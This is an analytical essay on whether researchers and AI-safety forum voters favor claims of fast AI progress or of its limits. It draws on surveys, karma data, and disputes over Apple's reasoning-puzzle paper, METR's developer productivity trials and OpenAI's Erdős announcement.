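Some reviewer biases at these conferences are small but measurable. In *Cite-seeing and Reviewing*, Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2022) used reviews from ICML 2020 and a 2021 conference on economics and computation to study whether reviewers give higher scores to papers that cite the reviewers' work. A citation raised the reviewer's expected score by up to 0.42 on ICML's six-point scale and by 0.23 on the other conference's five-point scale. An extra full point from one reviewer moved a paper up the rankings by 11% on average, so an extra 0.23 points would move it up about 2.5%.

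Simply comparing scores from cited and uncited reviewers would have been misleading. Reviewers whose work a paper cites may know more about its subject or may have asked to review it. Reviewers also readily notice when a paper fails to cite their own relevant work, and they may be right to lower its score. Stelmakh and colleagues adjusted for these and other explanations, but they couldn't assign citations at random, so some other difference could still be responsible.

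Their result doesn't directly measure the effect of beliefs, since a paper may cite a reviewer's work to contradict it. To test whether reviewers favor papers that agree with them, researchers could compare papers that support a reviewer's published claims about AI with papers that challenge those claims, using many of the same adjustments.

### What researchers think their colleagues believe

If machine learning reviewers favor conclusions they agree with, as the psychologists and parapsychologists did, the direction of the bias depends on what most of them believe. Many researchers seem to have been wrong about what their colleagues believe. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) asked researchers whether they agreed with a series of statements and what percentage of their colleagues they thought would agree.

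| Statement | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scaling up models | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88% | 65% |
| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some real sense | 51% | 49% |

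The largest error in the survey was the 30-point one about the potential of scaling up, which here means using more data and computing power. Suppose three researchers chosen at random from this population review a paper arguing that scaling won't be enough. If 47% of the population believed in scaling, most of the reviewers would be believers about 46% of the time. With the true figure of 17%, this would happen only 8% of the time. An author who expected a hostile reception might never write the paper, which would create a selection effect even if no reviews were biased.

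However, an AI enthusiast who expected a few more inventions could also disagree with the statement about scaling, because it covers "any important" problem and rules out new techniques. In the same survey, 57% agreed that recent large models were significant steps toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely, AI with broad, human-like abilities.

The sample may also be unrepresentative. The 327 respondents were about 5% of the researchers Michael and colleagues wanted to reach, and 58% of respondents were American, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main association. Many had heard about the survey on Twitter, which might have affected their predictions too if enthusiasts for scaling were especially vocal there.

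Later surveys also found a lot of skepticism. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports 303 complete responses, collected between November 2024 and January 2025, from researchers in NLP, machine learning, neuroscience and other fields. Only 29% agreed that current systems based on language models were intelligent. When respondents chose which entities were intelligent from a list of living things and machines, these systems ranked between ants and amoebas. Senior researchers were more skeptical, and about 77% of them disagreed that current systems were intelligent. This could matter for conferences because area chairs tend to be experienced researchers.

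But calling a system intelligent is different from saying what it can do. Only about a third of the respondents listed problem solving as something current systems lacked. Højer and colleagues also found that respondents who were trying to build intelligent systems were more likely to call current ones intelligent.

A survey for AAAI (2025), an association of AI researchers, asked more directly about scaling. According to TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy*, 76% of the 475 respondents thought that adding computing power and data to current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Models have improved a lot since these surveys, so researchers may be less skeptical now.

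Researchers can also underestimate their colleagues' enthusiasm. For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), experts estimated the probability that computer systems with conscious experience would exist by 2040, and guessed how their peers would answer. Those in AI research and policy guessed on average that their group's median answer would be 32%, but it was 50%. The question was about consciousness more than ability, and the group was different from the NLP researchers of 2022. Still, a reviewer or author who relies on a general impression of the field's beliefs could be wrong in either direction.

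## Do AI safety forums reward claims of fast progress over claims of limits?

No published study appears to compare the karma of claims of fast progress and claims of limits on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or the EA Forum. The direct evidence is mixed, and consists of complaints from skeptics, public scores and a few small analyses by users. Posts that doubt fast progress often do well on LessWrong, but the highest-scoring posts there are stories in which AI advances quickly. Who belongs to the forums and what people choose not to publish may matter as much as how readers vote, but there is even less evidence about either.

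### What users have measured

The closest thing to a measurement of this is an analysis of karma by topic. *I modeled how much LW karma crossposts get based on EA karma* (Kniejski, 2025) covers 189 posts that appeared on both LessWrong and the EA Forum between March and September 2025. Kniejski used each post's EA Forum karma as a rough measure of its quality, then looked at which topics did better or worse on LessWrong than predicted from that karma.

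Posts about AI risks, predictions and imagined futures earned about 150 karma on LessWrong for every 100 on the EA Forum. The figure was about 80 for news about AI safety and about 35 for posts on causes such as animal welfare. Compared with EA Forum readers, LessWrong readers seem to prefer speculation about AI to news about it. But Kniejski's categories don't separate forecasts that AI will stall from forecasts that it will take over. A few unusual posts also strongly influenced the results. One announced a video about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes humans within a few years, and got 243 karma on the EA Forum but only 54 on LessWrong.

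A larger study, *From paperclips to bombs*, classified 884 LessWrong posts about AI risk from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release. It labelled posts "abstract" if they discussed dangers such as a future superintelligence with the wrong goals, and "tangible" if they discussed dangers such as criminals using current models to write malware. After the release, the tangible share rose from 28.5% to 39.5%. LessWrong's writers apparently paid attention to what AI systems could do, but the study didn't compare how the two kinds of post scored.

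Its method could be used to answer the question about karma. The researchers downloaded each post's votes and trained a program to sort the posts, which matched the agreed human judgment on 85% of a 40-post test sample. Someone could build a similar program to separate posts that expect fast progress from posts that doubt it, then compare their karma. A gap in karma could still have causes other than bias.

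### One skeptic's record

Yarrow Bouchard writes on the EA Forum that AGI is much further away than many people there believe. In comments, she has said that readers downvote her even when she is clearly right. She said they did so when she gave standard definitions of machine learning terms and when she pointed out an error in a survey of forecasts, which the organizers later corrected. She also said she often saw this happen to other contributors.

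She suggested that a more popular user open an anonymous account and argue, as carefully as usual, that near-term AGI was very unlikely. She expected the account to earn far less karma per post than the user's existing one. This is a good test, but it needs a comparison, because a new account lacks its owner's reputation and friends and might earn less karma whatever the user argued. The user would also need to argue just as carefully for near-term AGI from a second new account.

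The replies to Bouchard were partly sympathetic. One user thought many readers do downvote arguments from people they see as outsiders, especially if they believe the arguments have already been refuted. The user advised her to make clear, honestly, that she didn't share the outsiders' other views. Bouchard objected that a forum shouldn't judge arguments by group membership. The user answered that the comment described how people vote but didn't defend it, and mainly blamed the least thoughtful quarter of voters.

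Bouchard also said that she hardly ever downvotes a comment for bad reasoning. She argued that on controversial subjects, people disagree about which reasoning is bad, so downvoting bad reasoning will on average mean downvoting the other side. The experiments on experts support her worry. But if everyone followed her rule, readers could learn little from votes about the quality of arguments, and a forum would have no easy way to hide the worst ones.

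Her own posts show no clear penalty for claiming that AI has limits. Of her 20 most recent posts as of October 2026, 12 have titles that doubt AI progress, question the evidence for it or report someone else's doubts. Those 12 had a median karma of 17.5, compared with 13.5 for the other eight, which were mostly about philanthropy and the effective altruism movement. In her most popular post, with 56 karma, she argued that self-driving cars were far from a solved problem. The only post with a negative score, −7, was about effective altruism.

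This comparison holds the author constant. However, readers who dislike her views on AI may vote against everything she writes, which would lower the scores of both groups of posts. She also has no recent posts arguing that AGI is near, so the comparison can't show how the same readers would have treated her if she had been an enthusiast. The scores also don't cover her comments, which were a large part of her complaint.

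### Confidence and tone

Some of Bouchard's posts give readers other reasons to vote against them. In *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, which got 8 karma, she put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000, and perhaps under 1 in 10,000. She also wrote that people confident of near-term AGI tended to have "alarming problems" in how they handled evidence.

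Its main argument was that AI systems learn too slowly. AlphaStar, a program that plays the computer game StarCraft II, needed the equivalent of 60,000 years of practice against itself to reach the top league. Bouchard used a deliberately high estimate of 23 years of practice for a human professional and still found that humans learn more than 2,500 times faster. She added that nobody could supply enough computing power or data to make up the difference. A reader could find this argument interesting and still think it was far too weak to justify odds of 1 in 10,000. Bouchard also asked why no language model had produced a correct new idea in any scientific field. That is no longer true, and some readers probably already doubted it in 2025.

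The post on self-driving cars made a much narrower claim and got seven times as much karma. Two posts can't establish that readers prefer narrow claims. But if readers do, comparing karma for posts about AI's limits and posts about its capabilities would be misleading when one side makes more sweeping claims.

The comments under another post provide a better comparison because they appeared in the same place. In *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, Bouchard (2025) predicted that AI investments would collapse and urged the EA community to reconsider its beliefs about AGI when that happened. The post got 39 karma even though Bouchard accused people of accepting prophecies about the end of the world on the basis of "fake graphs and gut intuition".

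The most popular reply, by a user called Mjreard, scored 38. Mjreard agreed that people in effective altruism expected AGI too soon, but thought the evidence didn't justify Bouchard's confidence. Mjreard also argued that even a 10% chance of AGI would justify the movement's work on it. Several of Bouchard's replies scored between 1 and 8. In one that scored 3, she wrote that LessWrong's real purpose was to disable people's critical faculties until they would accept nonsense.

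Readers of this discussion were evidently willing to reward mild skepticism. They may have disliked Bouchard's replies for their tone or because her skepticism went further, but the votes don't show which. People who open a post with that title may also be more skeptical than the forum's average reader.

One forum user, Linch, saw a risk of biased voting on their own comment. Linch had replied that people in effective altruism take AGI seriously mainly because the evidence supports it. Worried that the comment would appeal only to people who already agreed, Linch asked readers to upvote it only if "a version of you that's neutral" would do the same. The comment got 12 karma, but nobody knows how many voters followed the request.

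### The claim that people are rewarded for short timelines

Jessica Taylor argued in *The AI Timelines Scam*, a 2019 LessWrong essay, that people in AI had incentives to say that AGI was near, whether or not the evidence supported it. A researcher who promises that a breakthrough is near can attract money and attention, while colleagues may treat a critic of such promises as unhelpful. Most of the essay was about the AI field in general, so it is only indirect evidence about how people vote on LessWrong.

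The blogger Scott Alexander objected in the comments that Taylor had looked for bias in only one direction. He compared this to calling the Democratic Party a scam because family ties and advertising lead some people to support it, without asking whether the same is true of Republicans. He thought someone could have written an equally convincing essay about pressure toward long timelines, so hers shouldn't change anyone's mind about which bias was stronger. He suggested asking AI researchers what they would feel uncomfortable saying.

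Taylor replied that she could not have written an equally convincing essay about the opposite bias without lying. She also compared her essay to one side's case in court. Lawyers can argue for anything, she said, but a judge doesn't dismiss a case for that reason, because some cases turn out to be stronger than others.

But nobody was responsible for presenting the opposing case, and there are plausible pressures toward long timelines too. An academic may fear looking foolish, and a company may want to reassure regulators. Taylor's examples are good evidence that some people gain from predicting AGI soon, but much weaker evidence that the field as a whole leans toward such predictions. Alexander's proposed survey would help more than further examples.

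Valentine's *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025) was more directly about LessWrong. Valentine suggested that people there spread frightening predictions of imminent AGI partly for emotional reasons, possibly including early childhood trauma. Valentine argued that if the predictions hadn't come true by 2028, the community should ask why it had found them so convincing.

A commenter wondered how this could explain *AI 2027*, since the emotional habits of LessWrong's users could not have caused its authors' mistakes if they had never heard of LessWrong. Valentine answered that this would make little difference, because the community would still be amplifying the prediction. Votes can directly affect only how a prediction spreads, not whether someone makes it, although a writer who sees which predictions become popular may be tempted to make more like them.

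The commenter also called the idea about childhood hard to falsify, which seems right. A failed forecast would be evidence against short timelines but very little evidence about anyone's childhood, and a successful one wouldn't show that people had believed it for good reasons.

Both essays were themselves well received. By June 2026, Taylor's had 118 karma and Valentine's had 212.

### Skeptical posts with high karma

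LessWrong's *AI Timelines* page lists posts about how soon AI will reach various abilities, with each post's date and karma. Most titles are neutral, but 49 from 2022 to 2025 clearly express either an expectation of fast progress or doubt about it. The table gives the karma of those 49 posts in June 2026.

| Year | Posts expecting fast progress | Median karma | Highest | Posts doubting it | Median karma | Highest |
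|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 6 | 80 | 344 | 3 | 1 | 200 |
| 2023 | 5 | 37 | 136 | 4 | 44 | 127 |
| 2024 | 4 | 210 | 298 | 4 | 38 | 42 |
| 2025 | 9 | 21 | 696 | 14 | 97.5 | 376 |

Neither side had the higher median every year. Posts predicting fast progress did much better in 2022 and 2024, while posts skeptical of it did slightly better in 2023 and much better in 2025. But the most popular post each year predicted fast progress.

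These groups are very small, so moving one or two posts between columns could change a median a lot. A title can also be misleading. *Planes are still decades away from displacing most bird jobs* (2022), which got 172 karma, sounds like a limit claim but is a satire of AI skeptics, so the table leaves it out. The low median for enthusiastic posts in 2025 comes partly from short introductory pages and links to news, which rarely attract many votes.

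Still, the list suggests that LessWrong readers don't routinely ignore or vote down claims of limits. In 2025 they gave 376 karma to *A Bear Case*, which predicted disappointing progress, and 361 to *Recent AI model progress feels mostly like bullshit*. Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028*, about limits on computing power and data, got 202. A detailed critique of the forecasting models behind *AI 2027* also got 376, although someone can think a model is badly made and still expect AGI soon.

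Enthusiasm alone doesn't get a post much karma either. In 2023, a user called Super AGI posted three stories about AI systems waking up or escaping that scored −13, −14 and −16. On May 29, 2020, gwern posted the announcement of GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, and another user posted a review calling the GPT-3 paper disappointing. Both posts now have 67 karma.

Skeptics who offer to bet on their beliefs can also earn high karma. In April 2022, a post offering bets to people with short AI timelines got 200 karma. Eleven months later Matthew Barnett, one of the skeptics behind it, posted an early concession, which got 136. Readers may have upvoted both posts because they made a vague disagreement precise.

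On the EA Forum, Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) had 280 karma within about six months. It argued that people gave too much weight to the opinions of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and has long warned that AI could kill everyone. This shows that criticism of a famous figure can be popular, but it is weaker evidence about how the forum treats claims that AI is limited, because the post was mainly about Yudkowsky's reliability and the risk of catastrophe. A 2025 post on the same forum predicted that AGI would not exist or be imminent at the start of 2030. It called people who expect AGI soon insular and intolerant of disagreement, and it got 46 karma.

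### Weak and strong dissent

The LessWrong moderator quoted earlier thought that weak posts do better if they agree with the site's consensus, while strong posts often do best if they oppose it. Some scores in the list fit this. In 2022, *AGI in our lifetimes is wishful thinking* got 1 karma and *Why some people believe in AGI, but I don't* got −15, while several skeptical posts in 2025 got hundreds.

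However, it would be circular to call the first two weak because of their scores. Someone would have to hide the karma and ask independent readers to rate the arguments, much as GuessTheKarma did with pictures. The readers would need to include both enthusiasts and skeptics, since otherwise their ratings could have the same bias as the votes.

Some posts that claim limits get many comments despite low karma. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) had 26 karma and 117 comments. *We will be around in 30 years* (2022), which disputed the danger more than the technology, had 12 karma and 205 comments. Karma alone therefore understates the forum's interest in these posts. But low karma also moves a post down the front page, so it may start a long argument with a few committed readers and never reach most of the others.

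### Other reasons for a high score

The four most popular posts on the list, with between 418 and 696 karma, are all stories or scenarios about a future in which AI quickly becomes powerful. Readers may have voted for the beliefs behind them, but a detailed story about AI taking over is also more exciting than one about gradual improvements to office software. That excitement would attract votes even from readers who doubted the claims about AI capabilities. This explanation fits Kniejski's finding that imagined futures do particularly well on LessWrong.

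An author's reputation could raise the karma of either claims of fast progress or claims of limits. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who often writes about timelines, got 157 karma in 2025 for a post in whose title he mocked the hope that one more round of training would produce a leap in ability. In 2026 he got 201 for reporting that recent progress had shortened his timelines. He got only 52 for another post, in which he predicted that AI would greatly change engineering at AI companies before AGI. He can evidently publish either kind of claim without losing his audience. A newcomer making the same argument might be ignored, and if most established writers expect fast progress, their reputations will raise the average karma for claims of fast progress.

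Novelty may explain some of the high scores for skeptical posts in 2025. *AI 2027* appeared in April and attracted a lot of attention, so a good criticism of it was new and useful. Ten years earlier, or on a forum full of skeptics, the same criticism might have seemed obvious. If skeptical posts became common, novelty could instead favor claims of fast progress.

A post's karma also depends on the size of its audience. One EA Forum post argued that karma overrates subjects that everyone has an opinion on. Specialists in animal welfare and forecasting may ignore each other's technical work, but both will read about their shared movement. By the same reasoning, a general argument about when AGI will arrive, whether soon or late, should earn more karma than a careful study of why one method fails at one task. A technical study showing that a method succeeds would have the same disadvantage.

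Scores from different years are also hard to compare because the number of voters changes. FJehn (2021), in *Getting a feel for changes of karma and controversy*, asked whether old EA Forum posts had low karma because readers disliked them or because fewer people were around to vote. Later votes can make up some of the difference. One author replied that a 2015 post had stayed at about 10 karma for most of its life, then rose to 59 over a couple of years, partly because people kept linking to it. A forecast that later seems right could gain votes the same way, so its final score would show little about how readers first judged it.

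Karma and quality may still be related. An EA Forum user compared karma with the results of a later vote on the most valuable posts of the previous decade and found a correlation of 0.47, where 1 would be a perfect match. But more than half of the posts in that vote were missing from the 371 with the most karma. Both sets of voters also came from the same community, so a belief they shared could have raised a post in both rankings. High karma is therefore weak evidence that an argument is sound, especially when the argument supports something most voters already believe.

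### Do readers separate agreement from quality?

Agreement votes should make it easier to detect bias, if readers keep them separate from karma. *Overall karma vs agreement karma* found a strong relationship between the two scores on EA Forum comments. It also found some exceptions, where many people agreed with a comment but voted it down.

Biased voting would produce a strong relationship between upvotes and agreement votes, but fair voting could too. Readers may upvote whatever they agree with, or a good argument may earn upvotes and also persuade readers, who then mark that they agree. In the replies, one user thought the second explanation was closer to the truth but wouldn't take it for granted. Another thought the number of readers mattered most, because a comment seen by a thousand people will collect more of both kinds of vote than one seen by ten.

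The third explanation is incomplete, because extra readers make scores larger but don't determine whether they are positive or negative. If a comment has 10 karma and −10 agreement after 50 people read it, another 50 similar readers should move the scores further apart, to about 20 and −20. More readers will make the two scores rise together only if most comments already get the same sign on both.

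A better test would use individual votes, which the forums keep private. A researcher could check whether people who disagreed with comments doubting near-term AGI were more likely to downvote their karma than people who disagreed with equally good comments on the other side. This would not measure what readers believed before reading the comments, but it would avoid mistaking the effect of a large audience for bias.

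A commenter noticed that the comments with the most agreement mostly defended effective altruism or its leaders against criticism. Another pointed out that weighted voting might contribute to this, because longtime users have stronger votes and may be more loyal. Weighted voting could also favor claims of fast AI progress if users with stronger votes are more enthusiastic about AI capabilities than the average reader, or claims of limits if they are more skeptical. A count of voters would not show this advantage.

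### Who joins and who leaves

Forum votes reflect only the views of those who vote, even when they vote fairly. In a 2023 survey of LessWrong users cited by *From paperclips to bombs*, the median age was 29 and more than half of respondents worked in computing. Only 558 people answered, so the figures are rough. People who work with computers may see impressive uses of AI earlier than others do, but they also see its failures firsthand, so their profession alone doesn't show whether they favor claims of fast progress or claims of limits.

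Interest in AI risk is a more likely source of imbalance. Somebody who expects AGI within five years has a more urgent reason to join an AI safety forum than somebody who expects it in 80 years. Members would therefore tend to expect fast progress even if the forum treated both people equally well.

Users discussing Bouchard's AI bubble post disagreed about how much effective altruism's beliefs had been shaped by the movement's history. Bouchard blamed the influence of LessWrong. David Mathers, who had known some of the movement's early members in Oxford, thought they became interested in AI mainly through the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose institute was down the corridor. He recalled that they took AI risk seriously by about 2014, long before most of them thought AGI was close. They argued that even a small chance of catastrophe deserved attention.

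If Mathers is right, the movement originally selected people for their willingness to act on small probabilities, not for short timelines, and some of them may have become enthusiasts only when AI improved. Linch argued that history hardly mattered by 2025, since people who wanted to do as much good as possible would by then have noticed AI's importance without help from Bostrom or LessWrong. This is possible, but it can't be tested by looking only at people who joined.

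Skeptics may also leave faster. Suppose a forum starts with 700 enthusiasts and 300 skeptics, and each year 10% of the enthusiasts and 20% of the skeptics leave. If no one joins, skeptics will fall from 30% to 23% of members after three years. The remaining skeptics will find the forum slightly less welcoming, which may encourage more of them to leave.

People sometimes leave for reasons other than arguments about AI. One EA Forum user described growing to dislike LessWrong's culture and its influence on effective altruism, and being disgusted by accounts of sexual harassment. Such departures will make the forums more enthusiastic about AI only if people who object to the culture are also more skeptical about AI.

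Other skeptics stay on the forum but avoid the subject. When a LessWrong user worried about the site's focus on AI risk, someone replied that people who didn't share the concern could stay out of those discussions and nobody would hold it against them. If many skeptics do this, readers will see fewer objections than members actually have, and new voters will get the impression that informed people mostly agree.

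Moderation can favor either claims of fast progress or claims of limits. LessWrong's moderators review every new user's first contribution. They are strict about AI, which probably keeps out many confused dismissals of AGI, but also many excited accounts of conversations with a supposedly conscious chatbot. Unless the moderators publish what they reject, outsiders can't tell which they reject more often.

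### Jobs and funding

A contributor to the discussion *Why are you reluctant to write on the EA Forum?* reported that many people get jobs through the forum, possibly because of what they post there. Some of those jobs exist because donors think advanced AI may be dangerous soon. Someone who wants one of these jobs has a reason to write about short timelines and may hesitate to argue that the work isn't urgent.

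This pressure probably favors capability claims, but it doesn't affect everyone the same way. A researcher with a ten-year plan would prefer to believe that there is time to finish it. A writer with a skeptical newsletter may gain subscribers by attacking the forums. Funders have also offered prizes for criticism, which gives people a reason to argue against what the funders believe.

Critics may also worry about offending a particular funder. One LessWrong user had the impression that people who wanted support from Open Philanthropy, then a major funder of AI safety work, could safely criticize OpenAI but took a slight risk if they told Anthropic that its work was harmful. This impression concerns criticism of companies, so it doesn't show that the funder punished claims about AI's limits. But if it is accurate, writers were thinking about how a funder would react, and they may have done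 the same when writing about timelines.

It would be useful to know whether people change their stated timelines when they enter or leave an AI safety job. A change wouldn't prove that money had influenced them, since new evidence about AI might have led them to change both their job and their timelines. But if people with the same evidence gave shorter timelines in public than anonymously, incentives would be a more likely explanation.

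### Arguments that people keep to themselves

Jessica Taylor's essay describes an AI organization that expected AGI within about 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret because it feared that publishing them would help others build AGI sooner. A colleague of Taylor's called this a very good lie, because nobody could disprove it. The organization may have been sincere, but outsiders could not check, and they had to decide whether to trust its conclusion without seeing the full argument.

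The same fear can silence skeptics. Suppose a researcher believes that current models can't reach AGI because they lack a certain kind of memory, and thinks she knows how to add it. Her most convincing argument would explain exactly what is missing and why, but AI companies would learn from it what to build. If she is worried about AGI, she may publish only a vague statement that something important is missing, or say nothing.

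Voters could then treat her fairly and still give her little karma, since a vague argument deserves less than a precise one. Readers would see many detailed reasons to expect progress and few to doubt it, although skeptics privately had some of the best reasons for doubt. This selection effect would be strongest among skeptics who take the danger seriously, because those who think AGI is far away and harmless have no reason to keep quiet.

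People discuss this kind of secrecy on LessWrong, as in a 2023 post with 126 karma called *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*. Nobody knows how many claims about limits have gone unpublished for this reason. The number may be small, since it is easy to claim to have a brilliant argument that is too dangerous to share.

Secrecy also hides evidence for capability claims. Employees of AI companies often can't describe what an unreleased model can do, so the public debate may lag behind what they know. A reader who corrected for the silence of only one side, whether skeptics or companies, would lean too far toward that side's view. A vague argument from either side deserves some allowance for what its author can't say, but less confidence than an argument that others can check.

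## How were disputed claims about AI capabilities judged by each side?

Four public disputes that began in 2025 concerned claims that outsiders could at least partly check, two about AI's limits and two about its capabilities. Critics found flaws in three of the claims, and the researchers behind the fourth reported its main problems themselves. Several people then drew conclusions that those flaws didn't support. Nobody recorded what the participants believed beforehand, so we can only infer it from what they wrote.

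### Apple's puzzles

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a paper from Apple, tested several of these models on gradually harder versions of four kinds of puzzle, with 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten.

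A Claude model solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. But the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and with a few more they failed every time. Near that point they wrote shorter chains of thought, although they could have written much more. Giving them the solution method didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

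In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply dated June 10, Alex Lawsen (2025) blamed the test instead. Lawsen ran the experiments, and Anthropic's Claude Opus model did most of the writing. The reply pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution. In Apple's River Crossing puzzle, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a boat that holds three people, this is impossible for six or more pairs, but Apple had marked the models wrong for not solving those cases.

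Lawsen's second objection was that the models had run out of space, since Apple limited each answer to 64,000 tokens (short chunks of text). The first version of the reply assumed that a model had to rewrite its whole list of moves after every move. On that assumption, an answer could cover at most six or seven disks, almost exactly where the models began to fail. But commenters noticed that the models didn't rewrite the list after every move. At about 10 tokens a move, a single list for 12 disks fits within the limit, so lack of space can't explain failures at eight disks.

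Lawsen corrected the mistake but kept the conclusion, now arguing that the models had chosen to stop early. One model had indeed written that it would stop to avoid making its answer too long. The faulty assumption wasn't in Claude's own draft. A human who read a draft had suggested it, but most commenters had taken any mistakes in the reply to be Claude's hallucinations.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, although Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answered critics in a revised version of their paper. They argued against letting models use programs because the standard solutions are probably in the training data, and compared doing so to letting a student use software in a calculus exam. The programs suggest that the models had learned the method and had trouble carrying it out thousands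 of times in a row, but they don't show that the models could work out an unfamiliar puzzle.

In the revision, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They explained that six pairs would need a larger boat, which changes the puzzle, but they didn't say plainly in their answer to critics that the original version was impossible. They kept their main claim, and some of their evidence survived, because neither impossible puzzles nor a lack of space can explain the models' failures on smaller puzzles. On the eight-disk Hanoi puzzle, which takes 255 moves, the models typically went wrong after about 40. Most models also failed at River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

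The word "collapse" may still exaggerate what happened with the disks. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, it will solve the puzzle with five disks 73% of the time, with eight disks 8% of the time and with ten disks almost never. Its accuracy would seem to collapse even though its skill at each move never changed. This doesn't explain the failures at River Crossing, but Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the models may have seen few examples of that puzzle in training.

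By late 2026, the broad claim about barriers to reasoning had not held up. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a 199-page proof by an OpenAI model of a major result about the zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced. Lean, a program that checks every logical step of a proof, has confirmed it. The narrower finding, that models from early 2025 failed at some puzzles with known solutions, still stands.

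### METR's trial with developers

METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do, made the other claim about AI's limits in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced programmers listed real tasks from software projects they already worked on, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. Earlier research had mostly found that AI made programmers faster, but often on artificial tasks. In METR's trial, tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the programmers thought it had sped them up.

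METR's slowdown result spread widely. In *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, Birchtree's blogger recalled that the original study had been "all over the place", but found METR's February update only some time after it was published. The trial was good evidence about a small group of experts using early-2025 tools on code they knew well. It was much weaker evidence about programmers in general, and it couldn't show how long the slowdown would last.

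METR began a larger experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In its February 2026 update, METR (2026) gave these estimates:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the same developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

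METR itself warned that the numbers from its second experiment were "only very weak evidence" about the size of any speedup, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of developers said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

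Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 5% of the time on six of them and 50% on the other four, an average of 23%. If the developer withholds three of the four tasks where AI helps most, METR will measure an average saving of about 11%. Because of this kind of selection, METR thought its estimates probably understated the true speedup. In an independent reanalysis that fits this explanation, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated a 6% speedup overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

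People misread METR's update in both directions. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, warned about posts that presented it as proof of an 18% productivity boost, ignoring METR's warnings and the wide interval. On the other side, *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, stated that the estimate for the original developers was "essentially unchanged", although it had gone from 19% slower to 18% faster. METR had written the new figure as a speedup of −18%, which is easy to mistake for a slowdown, especially for a reader who expects one.

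METR (2026) surveyed people about how they use AI and found that respondents typically thought it had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group. They may have remembered that the developers in the first trial misjudged their own speed, which is a good reason for caution, or they may have been too attached to their organization's best-known result.

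Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, reached a much higher estimate for Anthropic, calculating that AI coding agents had more than doubled its researchers' output if a line of code was still worth as much as before. Each contributor there was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's estimate.

So the original result probably no longer describes experienced developers, but how much has changed since then is uncertain. Faster coding may also create work elsewhere. *Vibe Coding* reports data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. In that data, individual gains persisted up to May 2026, while bugs and code review time grew several times faster.

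### The Erdős announcement

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems, many of which Thomas Bloom has collected on a website. Bloom marks a problem "open" if he doesn't know of a solution. In the fall of 2025, the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney asked ChatGPT about one of these problems, and ChatGPT pointed him to a paper that had already solved it. According to Scientific American, Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who had recently joined OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find forgotten solutions to nine more.

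The claim became stronger as people repeated it. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Sellke wrote that the ten problems had been "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Other OpenAI researchers made similar claims, according to The Decoder.

Bloom called Weil's announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had only found papers that he hadn't known about. *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of OpenAI's rival Google DeepMind, called the announcement embarrassing. Weil deleted the post, and OpenAI staff who had spread it apologized.

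Bloom's objection was right, and it didn't come from hostility to AI. He said that GPT-5's literature search was already "useful and impressive enough" without exaggeration. The search was difficult. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), published the following month, correctly described the work as a literature search. It gives the example of a problem from a 100-page article that lists many other problems and has about 700 citations. A mathematician might have to look through hundreds of papers to find out whether anyone had solved it.

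Some skeptics inferred too much from the mistake. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, called it the latest sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was "looking ever fuzzier". The mistake was good evidence that OpenAI's staff had been careless, but poor evidence about what the next models could do. When someone withdraws a false claim of success, readers should return to roughly what they believed before they heard it, but they have little reason to become more skeptical than they were then.

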